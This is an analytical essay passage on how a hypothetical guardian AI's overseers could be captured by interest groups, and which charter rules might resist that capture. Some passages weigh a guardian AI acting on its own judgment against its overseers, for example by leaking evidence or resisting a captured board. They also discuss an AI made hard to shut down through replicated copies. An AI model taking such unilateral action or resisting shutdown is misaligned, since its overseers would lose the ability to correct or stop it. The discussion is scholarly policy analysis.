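The best objection to premise 5 may be that ordinary agencies have never had anything like a guardian AI watching them. It could identify who paid for every conference and which overseer's son had just got a job with an applicant. If it published all this, interest groups would find it much harder to influence anyone secretly.

But an obedient guardian would keep the information secret if the overseers told it to. Current ideas about AI safety tend to discourage an AI from acting on its own judgment here. *SIGMA* (2026) lists safety principles under which an AI should avoid drastic unilateral actions and not present information in ways designed to steer oversight decisions. These are sensible rules for an AI that might be misaligned, but a guardian that followed them probably wouldn't leak evidence to a newspaper.

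*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authorities, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. It calls it an unsolved problem to design an agent that accepts legitimate control but still refuses misuse. Even a solution might not help against capture, because captured overseers would hold their positions legally and most of their instructions would look reasonable.

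The guardian could do much more if its charter required it to publish certain facts and the overseers couldn't cancel that requirement. Such a requirement would seriously weaken premise 5, at least where capture works through jobs, gifts and secret meetings. It would help less if overseers had sincerely come to share an industry's outlook, since there might be nothing improper to report.

### If nobody can switch the guardian off

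The public can at least try to abolish a strongly captured agency. Suppose an agency does 10 units more harm than good each year. If legislators abolish it after 40 years, the total loss is 400 units. If a guardian does the same net harm and nobody can switch it off, the loss grows by 10 units a year for as long as it runs.

The overseers could order an obedient guardian to shut down, but captured overseers might not want to. Its founders might also have made shutdown difficult to stop an enemy from disabling it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how an institution could use advanced AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The institution would store copies of the AI in several places, so that no single attack could destroy them all, and use the original to check that later versions kept the same goals.

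Even if a shutdown were technically easy, people might depend on the guardian too much to risk it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He classes the influence of AI companies as reversible but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and he warns that governments may not know when they have passed the point of no return.

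Dependence can turn strong capture into weak capture without making anyone better off. In the earlier example, any loss above 20 counted as strong capture because the public could have switched to a treaty with inspections. Suppose states then dismiss their inspectors because the guardian does the job better, and the treaty becomes worthless. The dividing line rises from 20 to 60, so a loss of 50 that used to count as strong capture now counts as weak, because the public has nothing better to switch to. Overseers who wanted to keep their power would have a reason to let the alternatives decay.

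### Premise 6: small shifts and no reset

Moss and Carpenter, discussing work by the historian William Novak, compare special-interest influence to a chronic disease that needs constant treatment. For example, independent commissions reduced corruption among American legislators, but then special interests targeted the commissions. According to premise 6, this treatment would eventually stop for a guardian's overseers.

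Many institutions also change because of events nobody planned as a remedy. A war may discredit a government, or a new technology may bankrupt a powerful industry. In the United States, inflation helped end truckers' protection from competition. A guardian would try to prevent some of these events, especially wars, and might hold back disruptive technologies too. If it succeeded, it could make old arrangements, including bad ones, last longer.

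Rost describes three ways that a superintelligence's authority could grow beyond its original limits. Legislatures impressed by its work might give it one new task after another, each by a proper vote. It might exceed its authority in a crisis and get approval afterwards because it had succeeded. Or its authority might expand because the boundaries between subjects are unclear. Exemptions from a guardian's rules could grow in the same ways. A laboratory might get an exemption to fight an outbreak, keep it when the outbreak ends, and then argue that it already covers a closely related experiment.

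Emergency powers show why an automatic ending matters. A Roman dictator could serve for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days in 458 BC. Rost cites Giorgio Agamben's argument that in the twentieth century, emergency powers increasingly outlived the emergencies that justified them.

Shifts in opposite directions, such as one set of overseers being too generous to drug companies and the next too strict, might cancel out, but only if they have no overall bias. Suppose each decision moves policy one step, with a 55% chance of moving towards the industry and a 45% chance of moving away. After 100 decisions, the average movement is 10 steps towards the industry and the typical random variation is about as large, so there is roughly a 16% chance that policy has not moved that way. After 1,000 decisions, the average movement is 100 steps and the typical random variation is only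 about 32, so policy has almost certainly moved towards the industry, even though nobody could detect the bias in a single case.

That calculation assumes, as premise 6 claims, that nothing pushes policy back. Forethought's idea of reloading an original AI could provide a reset, since the original could check the overseers' decisions against the founding charter and catch those that broke it. But if the charter allowed the overseers to grant exemptions, the original might find that they had acted within their powers every time. The premise therefore seems plausible for a guardian with no scheduled review of its rules, and much less plausible for one whose exemptions expire unless the overseers justify them again. Even without a reset, the argument supports only a risk that grows over time, although its conclusion claims certainty.

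### Five defensible exemptions

Suppose a guardian bans work on a dangerous family of viruses, but the overseers may grant an exemption if they expect it to save more people than it kills. Suppose also that an escaped virus would kill 10 million people, and that a laboratory has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an escape each year if the guardian approves each experiment and a 2-in-10,000 chance if it doesn't. The guardian gives the overseers accurate figures, and they grant five exemptions over 18 years.

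| Year | Exemption | Argument for it | Extra lives saved per year | Extra expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A public laboratory may study a virus during an outbreak | It needs the virus to develop a vaccine | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | The company that makes the vaccine may keep the virus | The vaccine needs regular updates | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 | Four other companies may keep it too | Competition would lower the price | 6,000 | 4,000 |
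| 14 | All six laboratories may choose their own experiments | They have had no accidents, and waiting for approval delays treatments | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| 18 | Ten laboratories in other countries may join on the same terms | Poorer countries should share the benefits | 25,000 | 20,000 |

Every exemption passes the test when the overseers grant it. Together they save 62,000 lives a year, against 32,000 expected deaths. No company asked for the first one, but each exemption creates a group that wants to keep it and perhaps extend it. The vaccine maker hires a retired overseer in year 7. The five companies form an association in year 10. By year 18, the governments of ten more countries have laboratories to protect.

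In year 30, scientists find a way to make better vaccines without any live virus. The exemptions now save only 15,000 lives a year, but the expected deaths are still 32,000. The overseers would have refused the same 16 applications if they had first received them that year. But now they would have to revoke exemptions from companies and governments that had built laboratories and hired staff. The association pays for a study of the lives its members have saved, and argues that the world will need those members in the next outbreak. The overseers vote 6–3 against a review.

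The laboratories could also point to a perfect safety record. With these figures, there is about a 95% chance that no virus has escaped by year 30. Over the following century, the chance of at least one escape would be about 27%.

A critic could use the overseers' own test to show that the policy no longer served the public interest. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, the critic would also have to show that the association's campaign plausibly caused the vote. If the six overseers honestly believed that the laboratories would be needed again, and would have voted the same way without the campaign, the vote would be a mistake rather than capture. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened, especially if the risk estimates were secret.

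## Rules on who serves, for how long and what they do next

In the example of the five exemptions, the vaccine maker hired a retired overseer in year 7. The guardian's charter could have forbidden that. It could also have set different rules for how long overseers serve, how much they earn or how they get the job. Governments have tried most of these rules on ordinary officials, and researchers have measured some of the results.

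### Cooling-off periods

Cooling-off periods usually last a year or two. By the time former officials can lobby or join the industry, their contacts should be worth less, so companies should have less reason to tempt serving officials with future jobs.

These rules keep people out of the restricted jobs. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) studied American state legislators, using differences in when states adopted their laws. Without a law, 9.4% of departing legislators registered as lobbyists within two years. A law cut that share by 5.4 percentage points.

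It is less clear that the rules improve decisions. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) examined the state commissions that control electricity prices. If commissioners are generous to utilities because they hope to work for them, a law restricting such jobs should lower prices. The laws covered state employees in general and rarely mentioned utility commissioners, so states probably didn't pass them because of electricity prices. In data from 1960 to 1996, industrial customers paid 5% to 9% less in the first four years after a state passed its law, and then the effect disappeared. Prices for residential and commercial customers didn't change significantly.

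Even the temporary effect may be smaller than it looks. In the same estimates, industrial prices were already 3% to 4% lower in each of the five years before a law passed, although those differences were not statistically significant. Measured from that level, prices fell about half as much.

Law and Long suggest that the effect faded because commissioners eventually had to let utilities pass on rising costs, or because the utilities found other ways to influence them, such as campaign contributions. Industrial customers may have gained because they could still hire former commissioners. If so, the laws partly replaced one interest group's influence with another's.

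The evidence from municipal bonds is more encouraging. Fisman and colleagues describe research by Brancaccio and Kang on state laws that restrict the later jobs of officials who help issue these bonds. The bonds became simpler, as we would expect if the banks that sell them had lost some influence.

The main drawback is that such rules discourage some people from seeking the job. Fisman and colleagues found that after a state restricted lobbying, the average race attracted 0.14 fewer new candidates than the usual 0.92, and the share of candidates who ran unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points from 31%. Independents and moderates were the most likely to stay away.

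A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a person could earn $80,000 a year as a legislator, $160,000 as a lobbyist or $140,000 in an ordinary job. A moderate who values holding office at $30,000 a year, and who is sure to win, plans to serve for one year and then lobby for two. That plan is worth $110,000 + $160,000 + $160,000 = $430,000, slightly more than the $420,000 from three years in the ordinary job. If a law imposes a one-year wait before lobbying, the total falls to $110,000 + $140,000 + $160,000 = $410,000, and the moderate doesn't run. A committed campaigner who values office at $100,000 a year would run either way and would never leave to lobby.

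Overseeing a guardian AI would be such an important job that there would probably be no shortage of applicants. But a rule that deters people who care about money leaves more places for people with a cause, and a movement can capture the overseers too. The effect on the overseers' ability is harder to predict. Fisman and colleagues found mixed results on education. Gamalerio and Trombetta (2025) studied an Italian law that delays former politicians' moves into the bureaucracy and state-owned companies. Fisman and colleagues report that this law led to better-educated politicians, possibly because those jobs had been a refuge for people with few other prospects.

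Jabotinsky (2021), in *Revolving Doors*, argues that cooling-off periods can backfire, because the prospect of a well-paid job later lets agencies hire top experts cheaply. As a historical example, Ernst (2023) describes research on early American bank supervisors, who recruited competent staff at low pay on the promise of careers in banking. Jabotinsky doesn't test the argument, though, and a guardian could afford to pay its few overseers well.

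A bigger problem for overseers is that a short wait hardly reduces the value of a reward. If an overseer values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, a company can make up for a two-year delay by raising a $10 million offer to $11.1 million. Emery and Faccio found that former officials stopped helping companies win contracts about two years after leaving government. A two-year wait might therefore remove the innocent reason for hiring a former overseer, their fresh knowledge, while hardly reducing the value of a payment for a favour.

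The rule would also have to cover more than the obvious employers. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo report that 495 of 6,430 directors and executives at the largest American companies had worked in government. Only 128 of the 495 had stayed in the same sector. More than a third had joined their company within two years of leaving government. The actual gaps, as opposed to any the law required, were much shorter for people from Congress and the Federal Reserve than for people from the SEC or the Justice Department. They conclude that restrictions should differ between agencies. For a guardian, whose decisions would affect almost every sector, that probably means very broad restrictions.

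### A lifetime ban with a pension

A charter could go further and permanently ban former overseers from working for, advising or taking money from anyone the guardian restricts, and give them a generous pension in return. De Chiara and Schwarz propose a ban only for officials who reported no danger. When dangers are rare, that would cover nearly all overseers, so the charter might as well apply the same rule to everyone.

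Nobody seems to have tested this combination, so we can only infer how it would work. An ordinary agency with thousands of staff couldn't afford it, but a guardian with only a few overseers could. Suppose nine overseers serve for 12 years each and then receive $5 million a year for 25 years. The pensions would cost about $94 million a year on average, compared with the $10 billion that the virus exemption in the earlier example was worth to five firms.

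The pension should also help with recruitment. In Fisman and colleagues' model, moderates stay away because they would lose income, which a pension can replace. A pension would not make up for the loss of a profession, though. A virologist who became an overseer at 45 would have to give up virology for good, since almost any laboratory might want something from the guardian. Most applicants would therefore probably be near the end of their careers.

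A company could most easily get around the ban by rewarding somebody other than the overseer. It could hire the overseer's son, or give $50 million to a foundation that the overseer runs. The charter could forbid former overseers to run any organisation that takes money from interested parties, but barring all their relatives from most large employers would be cruel.

In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a reward influences later overseers only if they can see it. Investigators can probably see it too, so a tribunal could cut the pension of any former overseer whose family or foundation had received a suspicious benefit. The tribunal would sometimes punish the innocent, because a company may have hired a former overseer's son for his skills. It would also need to be independent of the current overseers, who might hope for similar benefits.

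### Higher pay

A high salary gives officials more to lose. Suppose an overseer has eight years left and earns $5 million a year more than anyone else would pay, so dismissal would cost them $40 million. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, a bribe has to exceed $20 million to be worth taking. If the chance is 5%, it only has to exceed $2 million. So higher pay should do little to deter bribery without good detection.

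Studies of corruption broadly fit this. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied public hospitals in Buenos Aires during a crackdown on corruption in the 1990s. The prices hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by about 15% when auditing began. Purchasing officers' pay made no difference to prices while auditing was most intense, but better-paid officers got lower prices later, when auditing had eased but not stopped.

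Higher pay can also fail to reduce corruption. Ghana doubled its police officers' salaries in 2010, partly to curb bribery. Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang compared the bribes that truck drivers paid there and in neighbouring countries, and found that Ghana's police demanded more in bribes after the raise. Across developing countries, Caroline Van Rijckeghem and Beatrice Weder found less corruption where civil servants earned more relative to factory workers, but that may be because honest governments are better able to pay well.

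If a guardian reported every secret payment, bribery would almost certainly be detected, so a good but ordinary salary might be enough to prevent it. But overseers don't risk dismissal by accepting a legal job offer, especially one that comes after they have left. Extra money would therefore be more useful in a pension that overseers lose if they accept a forbidden reward than in a salary, which they will already have spent. Neither a pension nor a higher salary would change the mind of an overseer who sincerely shares an industry's outlook.

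### Longer terms

Short terms seem like a defence against capture, because they give officials less time to form relationships with an industry. Tirole suggested that collusion grows over time, as the two sides come to trust each other with larger favours and can threaten to reveal past ones. After a scandal at Italy's central bank in 2005, the government proposed limiting the governor's term.

Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) gives a reason to expect the opposite. Officials may want to do a good job but also want future employers and colleagues to think they are competent. A company can exploit this by complaining publicly whenever an official is wrongly tough and keeping quiet whenever one is wrongly lenient. Officials then make the decisions that provoke the fewest complaints. Leaver calls this "minimal squawk" behaviour, using a phrase the economist George Hilton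 coined in 1972.

Suppose half of all regulators are able and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the rest do so 60% of the time. The right decision is equally likely to be tough or lenient. If everyone follows the evidence, observers learn nothing about a regulator's ability from a lenient decision and still put the chance that the regulator is able at 50%. After a tough decision, they learn from the company's complaint or silence whether it was right. The chance that the regulator is able rises to 60% if the decision was right and falls to 20% if it was wrong.

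A less able regulator who is tough can therefore expect a reputation of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%, less than the 50% from being lenient. An able regulator who is tough can expect 56%. So less able regulators have a reason to be lenient even when the evidence favours toughness.

This temptation is stronger in short terms because life after the job matters more. Leaver measures the weight on reputation, relative to the satisfaction of deciding well, as

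δ = 1 / ((1 + i)^(T+1) − 1)

where T is the length of the term in years and i is the official's discount rate. At a rate of 5%, δ is about 3.6 for a four-year term, 2.9 for five years and 1.4 for ten. Suppose the regulator values a correct decision as much as having everyone certain of their ability. The less able regulator then starts to give in when δ passes 3.3. A four-year term would lead to some undeserved leniency, and a five-year term would not.

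Leaver tested this on 99 electricity companies in 39 American states between 1982 and 1990. When a company's costs fall, a tough commission opens a review that could cut the company's prices. Longer terms should mean fewer of these reviews if long-serving commissioners are easier to buy, and more if commissioners are trying to avoid complaints.

Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen the most and zero for those whose costs had risen the most. An extra year in the term was also associated with savings of about $20 a year for the average household. Leaver concludes that the data reject the capture hypothesis.

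The evidence for minimal squawk is less conclusive. Commissioners with longer terms also have more time to learn the job, which could explain the extra reviews. Leaver points out that reviews dropped suddenly after states shortened terms, before anyone had lost experience, but doesn't claim to have ruled out learning. The records also don't consistently show whether the company or the commission requested a review. And companies may have relied on complaints only because existing rules had made bribes and job offers difficult, so Leaver warns against treating the results as an argument for lifetime appointments. Nearly all the terms in the data were between four and ten years.

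Restrictions on later employment can unintentionally shorten service. In Law and Long's small sample of 97 departing utility commissioners, those legally barred from working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others, probably because each extra year in office adds cases they can't work on later. In contrast, the legislators in Fisman and colleagues' study became more likely to seek re-election, because a lobbying ban makes leaving less attractive but doesn't grow with time served.

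Minimal squawk seems a serious danger for a guardian AI's overseers. A company wrongly refused an exemption knows it and can complain, but the people endangered by a wrongly granted one may never find out. This is a reason to give overseers a long, non-renewable term, perhaps 12 or 18 years. It also supports Leaver's suggestion of appointing more older civil servants and fewer mid-career academics, who depend more on their peers' respect.

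Long terms would also slow anyone trying to fill the board with allies. With nine overseers and staggered 18-year terms, a seat opens every two years, so a bloc that won every vacancy would need about ten years to get a majority. With nine-year terms, it would need about five years. But an overseer already won over by an interest group would stay longer too.

### Rotation

Officials could regularly change which organisations they deal with instead of leaving sooner. A new official has no friendships to protect and may notice what the last one overlooked. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, recommended in *Bank Supervision* (2024) that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation consider rotating the case managers who oversee its large banks, as other bank regulators already do. The corporation disagreed, saying that case managers are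 themselves a defence against capture. The GAO repeated its advice in 2026, Banking Dive reported.

The GAO did not measure whether rotation works. The best evidence comes from auditing, where American rules require the partner in charge of a public company's audit to step down after five years. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz used regulators' confidential data on audits between 2008 and 2014, including 2,385 compulsory rotations. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look. Audit firms also used "shadowing" to prepare for the change of partner.

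Rotation may still be useful despite this. The five-year limit may have removed partners before any harm appeared. The same accounting firm also kept the client throughout, and a new partner at a firm that wants to keep its client has much the same incentives as the old one.

Rotation between organisations with different incentives can make a large difference. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks. *Inconsistent Regulators (2012)* found that the federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as the state ones. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal supervision, and more banks failed in states whose supervisors were especially lenient. The schedule is fixed in advance, so federal supervisors could not have produced the difference by choosing the worst banks. But the study shows the value of a stricter supervisor, and a new one from the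 same lenient office might change nothing.

When examiners rotate, knowledge of the bank is lost. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied 25,245 examinations of American bank holding companies. A model using public data and earlier ratings could explain 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings. Examiners' ratings differed more from the model's predictions when they worked on site or were based near the bank, and these differences helped predict how the bank later behaved. Closeness therefore seems to give examiners real information, though the New York Fed case suggests it can also make them deferential. Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that some examiners are persistently tougher than others, so rotation would at least stop one bank from keeping a lenient examiner for decades.

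A guardian would make rotation easier, because it could brief a new overseer on everything the last one knew. The overseers could take turns leading on viruses, weapons and AI, or the charter could require each application to go to a random panel of three, so that nobody would know in advance which overseers to win over.

Random panels, however, can approve requests that the full board would reject. An applicant with three allies among nine overseers would lose a full-board vote if the other six opposed the request. But those allies would have a 23% chance of forming a majority on a random panel of three. An applicant who could try five times would have about a 72% chance of winning at least once. Panels might suit routine requests, but requests for dangerous exemptions should go to the full board.

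### Choosing overseers by lot

Choosing overseers by lottery would prevent governments and companies from placing their candidates on the board. They also could not realistically court future overseers in advance, because any of several billion adults might be chosen. The University of Oxford's *Citizen juries for government decisions could curb corruption, new research suggests* describes how random selection could block some of the informal channels through which wealthy people influence policy.

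France has a well-known example of ordinary people taking on a technical subject. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) describes how 150 randomly selected citizens met over seven sessions in 2019 and 2020 to propose ways of cutting the country's emissions. President Macron promised to send their proposals to parliament "unfiltered".

According to the Observatoire des multinationales' *Who's after the French Citizens' Climate Convention?*, business groups had mostly not taken the assembly seriously, but after Macron's promise they lobbied hard to weaken the proposals while the government drafted its bill. The Observatoire campaigns against corporate influence, so its account is not neutral, but the sequence is plausible. The episode doesn't show that the citizens could resist lobbying, because companies apparently focused on the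 government's bill instead. If citizens chosen by lot controlled a guardian, every interest group would take them seriously from the start.

Mehr Demokratie's *France draws lots again* describes a potentially better test. In Lille, 50 citizens chosen by lot are deliberating from September to December 2026 alongside 11 members of parliament and 15 to 20 representatives of civil society organisations. It would be useful to know whether the citizens' opinions move towards those of the organised groups.

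The usual objection to choosing overseers at random is that they would lack expertise. Grist raised the worry that converting a country's energy system may be too technical for randomly selected people to master in a few months. This objection is weaker here because a guardian AI could patiently explain the science to anyone. But newcomers would be less likely to notice a badly framed question, and a company's offer of an ordinary salary might mean more to them than to a wealthy former minister.

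A small board chosen by lot could also be unrepresentative by chance. If 40% of people supported a movement to lift the ban on some technology, its supporters would have about a 27% chance of getting a majority on a board of nine, compared with about 2% on a jury of 101.

Bagg (2022), in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, doubts that wider participation prevents capture by itself. Bagg would rather have randomly selected citizens check what officials do than make laws, because lawmaking is an open-ended task. Running a guardian is also very open-ended, so a large jury seems better suited to a narrow question, such as whether an overseer broke the rule on outside rewards. As a compromise, the overseers themselves could be drawn at random from a pool of a few hundred people who had passed a competence test. That would keep most of the expertise, but interest groups would then try to influence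 who got into the pool.

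## Dividing, exposing and checking the overseers' power

Interest groups would try to get around almost any rule about who becomes an overseer. A charter could also make a captured overseer less useful to them, by dividing the board's power or by letting outsiders see and contest what it does. It could even give the guardian the power to resist a captured board, though this is probably the most dangerous of these remedies.

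### Two boards instead of one

An official who has all the damaging information about a company can tell how much the company would gain from the official's silence. Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) showed that splitting regulatory tasks among several self-interested regulators can make it harder for them to sell their silence. The company may still have just as much to gain, so this approach differs from reducing its stake.

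As a simplified example, suppose a laboratory may have two flaws, a weak air filter and an unusually contagious virus. An exemption is worth $100 million to the laboratory if the overseers know of neither flaw. It is worth $30 million if they know of one, because they then attach strict conditions, and nothing if they know of both. Suppose also that every dollar the laboratory spends on an overseer gives the overseer a dollar's worth of benefit.

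A single overseer who finds a weak filter and a harmless virus knows that hiding the filter problem is worth $70 million to the laboratory. The overseer can demand a bribe of that size, so the reward for honesty has to be $70 million. Now suppose one board inspects filters, another inspects viruses, and neither sees the other's findings. If the virus board has reported a dangerous virus, hiding the filter problem is worth only $30 million, but the filter board doesn't know whether this has happened. The filter board can therefore demand at most $30 million if it wants to be sure the laboratory will accept, and a reward of that size is enough to keep it honest.

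Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators making only such safe offers. A bolder filter board could ask for $70 million and report the flaw if the laboratory refused. The reward would then have to go back up to $70 million. Real officials might well be cautious, because a laboratory that refuses an explicit demand can report it to the police, but hinting at a future job is much less risky.

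Dividing an agency can also backfire. Moss and Carpenter point out that, on McCarty's account, the problem in a complicated field like finance may be that even honest regulators know too little. Splitting an agency then leaves each part with fewer experts and makes it more dependent on the industry. Moss and Carpenter also describe research by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar which suggests that expertise matters a lot. Three American public health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, developed their own scientific expertise and kept some independence from industry, while the bureau that regulates firearms has been much less independent of gun dealers.

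A guardian could supply both boards with facts, so the loss of expertise would matter less. But the guardian would have all the information that either board had, so the boards would be separate in name only if each could ask it about the other's cases. The charter would have to require separate briefings until both boards had reported. Somebody would then have to review both sets of findings together, because a weak filter and a contagious virus are far more dangerous in combination.

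The charter could also require both boards to approve every exemption, so that a drug company would have to win over two boards instead of one. But if revoking an exemption also required both boards' approval, a bad exemption could be harder to remove. In the earlier example of the virus laboratories, the overseers voted 6–3 against reviewing exemptions that no longer saved more lives than they risked. With two boards, the laboratories would need to keep only one on their side to block a revocation. It seems better to require both boards' approval to grant or renew an exemption but let either board revoke it. A laboratory's competitors could exploit this by lobbying the more sympathetic board, but restoring a wrongly revoked exemption is usually easier than repairing the harm from a pandemic.

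### An advocate for the public

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed another way to make capture harder in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under what they call tripartism, a public-interest group would join the dealings between a regulator and a firm. The group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and be able to sue or prosecute the firm under the same law. A firm that had won over the regulator would still have to deal with the group.

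The firm might try to capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for the role, so that a group that becomes too lenient can lose its place to a tougher one. They also recognised that an overly zealous group might wreck cooperation that benefits everyone.

In another model, Laffont and Tirole treat advocacy groups as watchdogs who can use a public hearing to change a proposed rule, even if the regulator identifies with the industry. Whether it is better for a monopoly's customers to cover all of its costs or for the government to pay part of them depends partly on how effective the watchdogs are. This is presumably because customers who see inflated costs on their bills have a reason to object, while taxpayers hardly notice a subsidy. The people endangered by a virus exemption would be more like the taxpayers.

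Most American states have a weaker version of tripartism for electricity. When a commission sets prices, a public office represents consumers, and its lawyers and economists can challenge the utility's figures. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that commissions tended to allow utilities lower returns in states with such an advocate, though those states may already have had more consumer-minded politicians, which could explain part of the difference. Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, studied Florida, where the advocate often negotiated directly with utilities. Such settlements accounted for most of the value of the state's electricity price cuts over about 25 years.

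The political scientist William Gormley found that professional advocates had more influence on technical questions, while grassroots groups did better on simpler ones. Most decisions about a guardian's exemptions would be technical, which favours a professional office.

California lets consumer groups challenge proposed insurance price increases and makes insurers pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to the outcome. The most active group, Consumer Watchdog, says it has saved policyholders billions of dollars. Insurers complain that the challenges cause delays and that the fees give groups a reason to object. Both sides have a financial stake in the programme. Daniel Schwarcz, whose work on insurance regulation Moss and Carpenter summarise, thinks that for such programmes to work, the representatives must be united and focused, and their organisations must have both legitimacy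 and expertise.

A charter could fund an advocate through a compulsory levy, which could solve much of the problem Olson described. In the earlier example, a levy of 1.25 cents per person would have matched the five firms' campaign.

Schwarcz's conditions would be harder to meet. Nearly all electricity customers want lower bills, but the public has no common aim for virus research. Some people need the medicine, while others only bear the risk. One solution is to have the advocate argue against every exemption, since the applicant will already be arguing for it. Kwak similarly suggests that agencies employ independent "devil's advocates". The overseers would have to remember that this advocate was hired to object, and not treat each objection as a sincere warning.

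Secrecy is a bigger problem. Ayres and Braithwaite would share the regulator's information with every member of the group, but some of a guardian AI's information could help people build weapons. If only ten vetted members could see it, neither the rest of the group nor a rival group that wanted its role could tell whether those ten had been captured.

### Hearings, courts, reviewers and reporters

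Public advocates need a chance to intervene before the overseers decide. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments on it. Scholars disagree about why this might prevent capture. In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that such procedures help elected politicians stop officials from putting an outside group's interests first. Steven Croley (2008) thinks they mainly give agencies more independence from politicians. Congress and the regulated firms would watch an agency closely anyway, so open procedures help weaker groups the most.

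Moss and Carpenter also describe a study of the US Department of Transportation by Susan Webb Yackee, who thinks that comments from state and local officials may deter capture by offsetting those from business. City health departments could do the same for a guardian's overseers, since they know how local outbreaks unfold and don't profit from exemptions. But they could comment only on what the overseers published, and could say little of use if the overseers left the name of the virus out of a notice.

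Courts can examine secret evidence in private. Elizabeth Magill argues that judges are often good at noticing when the logic or evidence behind a decision is weak, and that lifetime tenure makes them harder to capture than regulators. But nobody may have the right to sue over a tiny risk, and a court can't undo a pandemic. A charter could address both problems by letting the public advocate sue and by delaying most exemptions until the court has ruled. The judges would also need to question the guardian themselves. Even then, a court would be better at catching a badly supported exemption than one that rests on a debatable judgment about risk.

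A central reviewer could check whether decisions still make sense years later. Livermore and Revesz want the White House office that reviews American rules to look harder at cases where an agency has failed to act and to encourage agencies to re-examine old rules. Re-examination makes capture harder because a firm has to win repeatedly. Suppose an independent reviewer checks each exemption every five years and has a 30% chance of rejecting a bad one each time. The chance of a bad exemption surviving six reviews is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If an interest group has captured the reviewer, or if all six reviews repeat the same mistake, the chance could be close to 100%.

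The White House office's broad remit may help protect it from capture. But a guardian's overseers would already deal with every industry, so an equally broad reviewer would be no better protected than they are. A reviewer can also give an industry a second chance to lobby. In 2011 the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy organisation, found that around 65% of the people who had attended the White House office's meetings with outsiders over about a decade represented regulated industries, roughly five times as many as represented public-interest groups.

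Journalists have helped against capture mainly when they had a story readers could picture. David Moss and Mary Oey studied three cases in which weakly organised groups beat better-organised ones. One was the toxic waste law that followed the news from Love Canal. In each case, Congress made significant progress after horror stories appeared in the press. Alexander Dyck, Moss and Luigi Zingales found that American lawmakers in the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns on an issue after an exposé about it. Newspapers had a commercial reason to print these stories, and voters could punish lawmakers who ignored them.

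A guardian's overseers might not have to face voters, and reporters have little to describe when a risk hasn't caused a disaster. The charter could help by requiring the guardian to publish near misses. Reporters could write much more easily about a filter that failed for nine minutes while staff were handling a lethal virus than about a one-in-a-million risk.

### Monitors who work inside

All these outsiders depend on what others tell them. Bank regulators have long tried to reduce this dependence by stationing examiners inside the largest banks, and AI companies began trying something similar in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and cited embedded bank supervisors as a precedent. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced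 AI models, had begun work at the company. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the six with equipment and workspace, and can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. A guardian's monitors would watch the regulator rather than a company the regulator might restrict, but both kinds of monitor could lose their independence if the organization they watch supplies their equipment and workspace or can require redactions.

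METR's early reports show how much redaction matters. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

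In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that a resident monitor can disagree with its host in public, though the disagreement was fairly mild.

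Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the monitor's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Monitors of a guardian's overseers would face a similar problem. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but there are no agreed rules for how much risk an exemption may carry.

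OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access appears much more restricted than Altman promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks of access to a few models and will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, it can say which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its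 unredacted findings.

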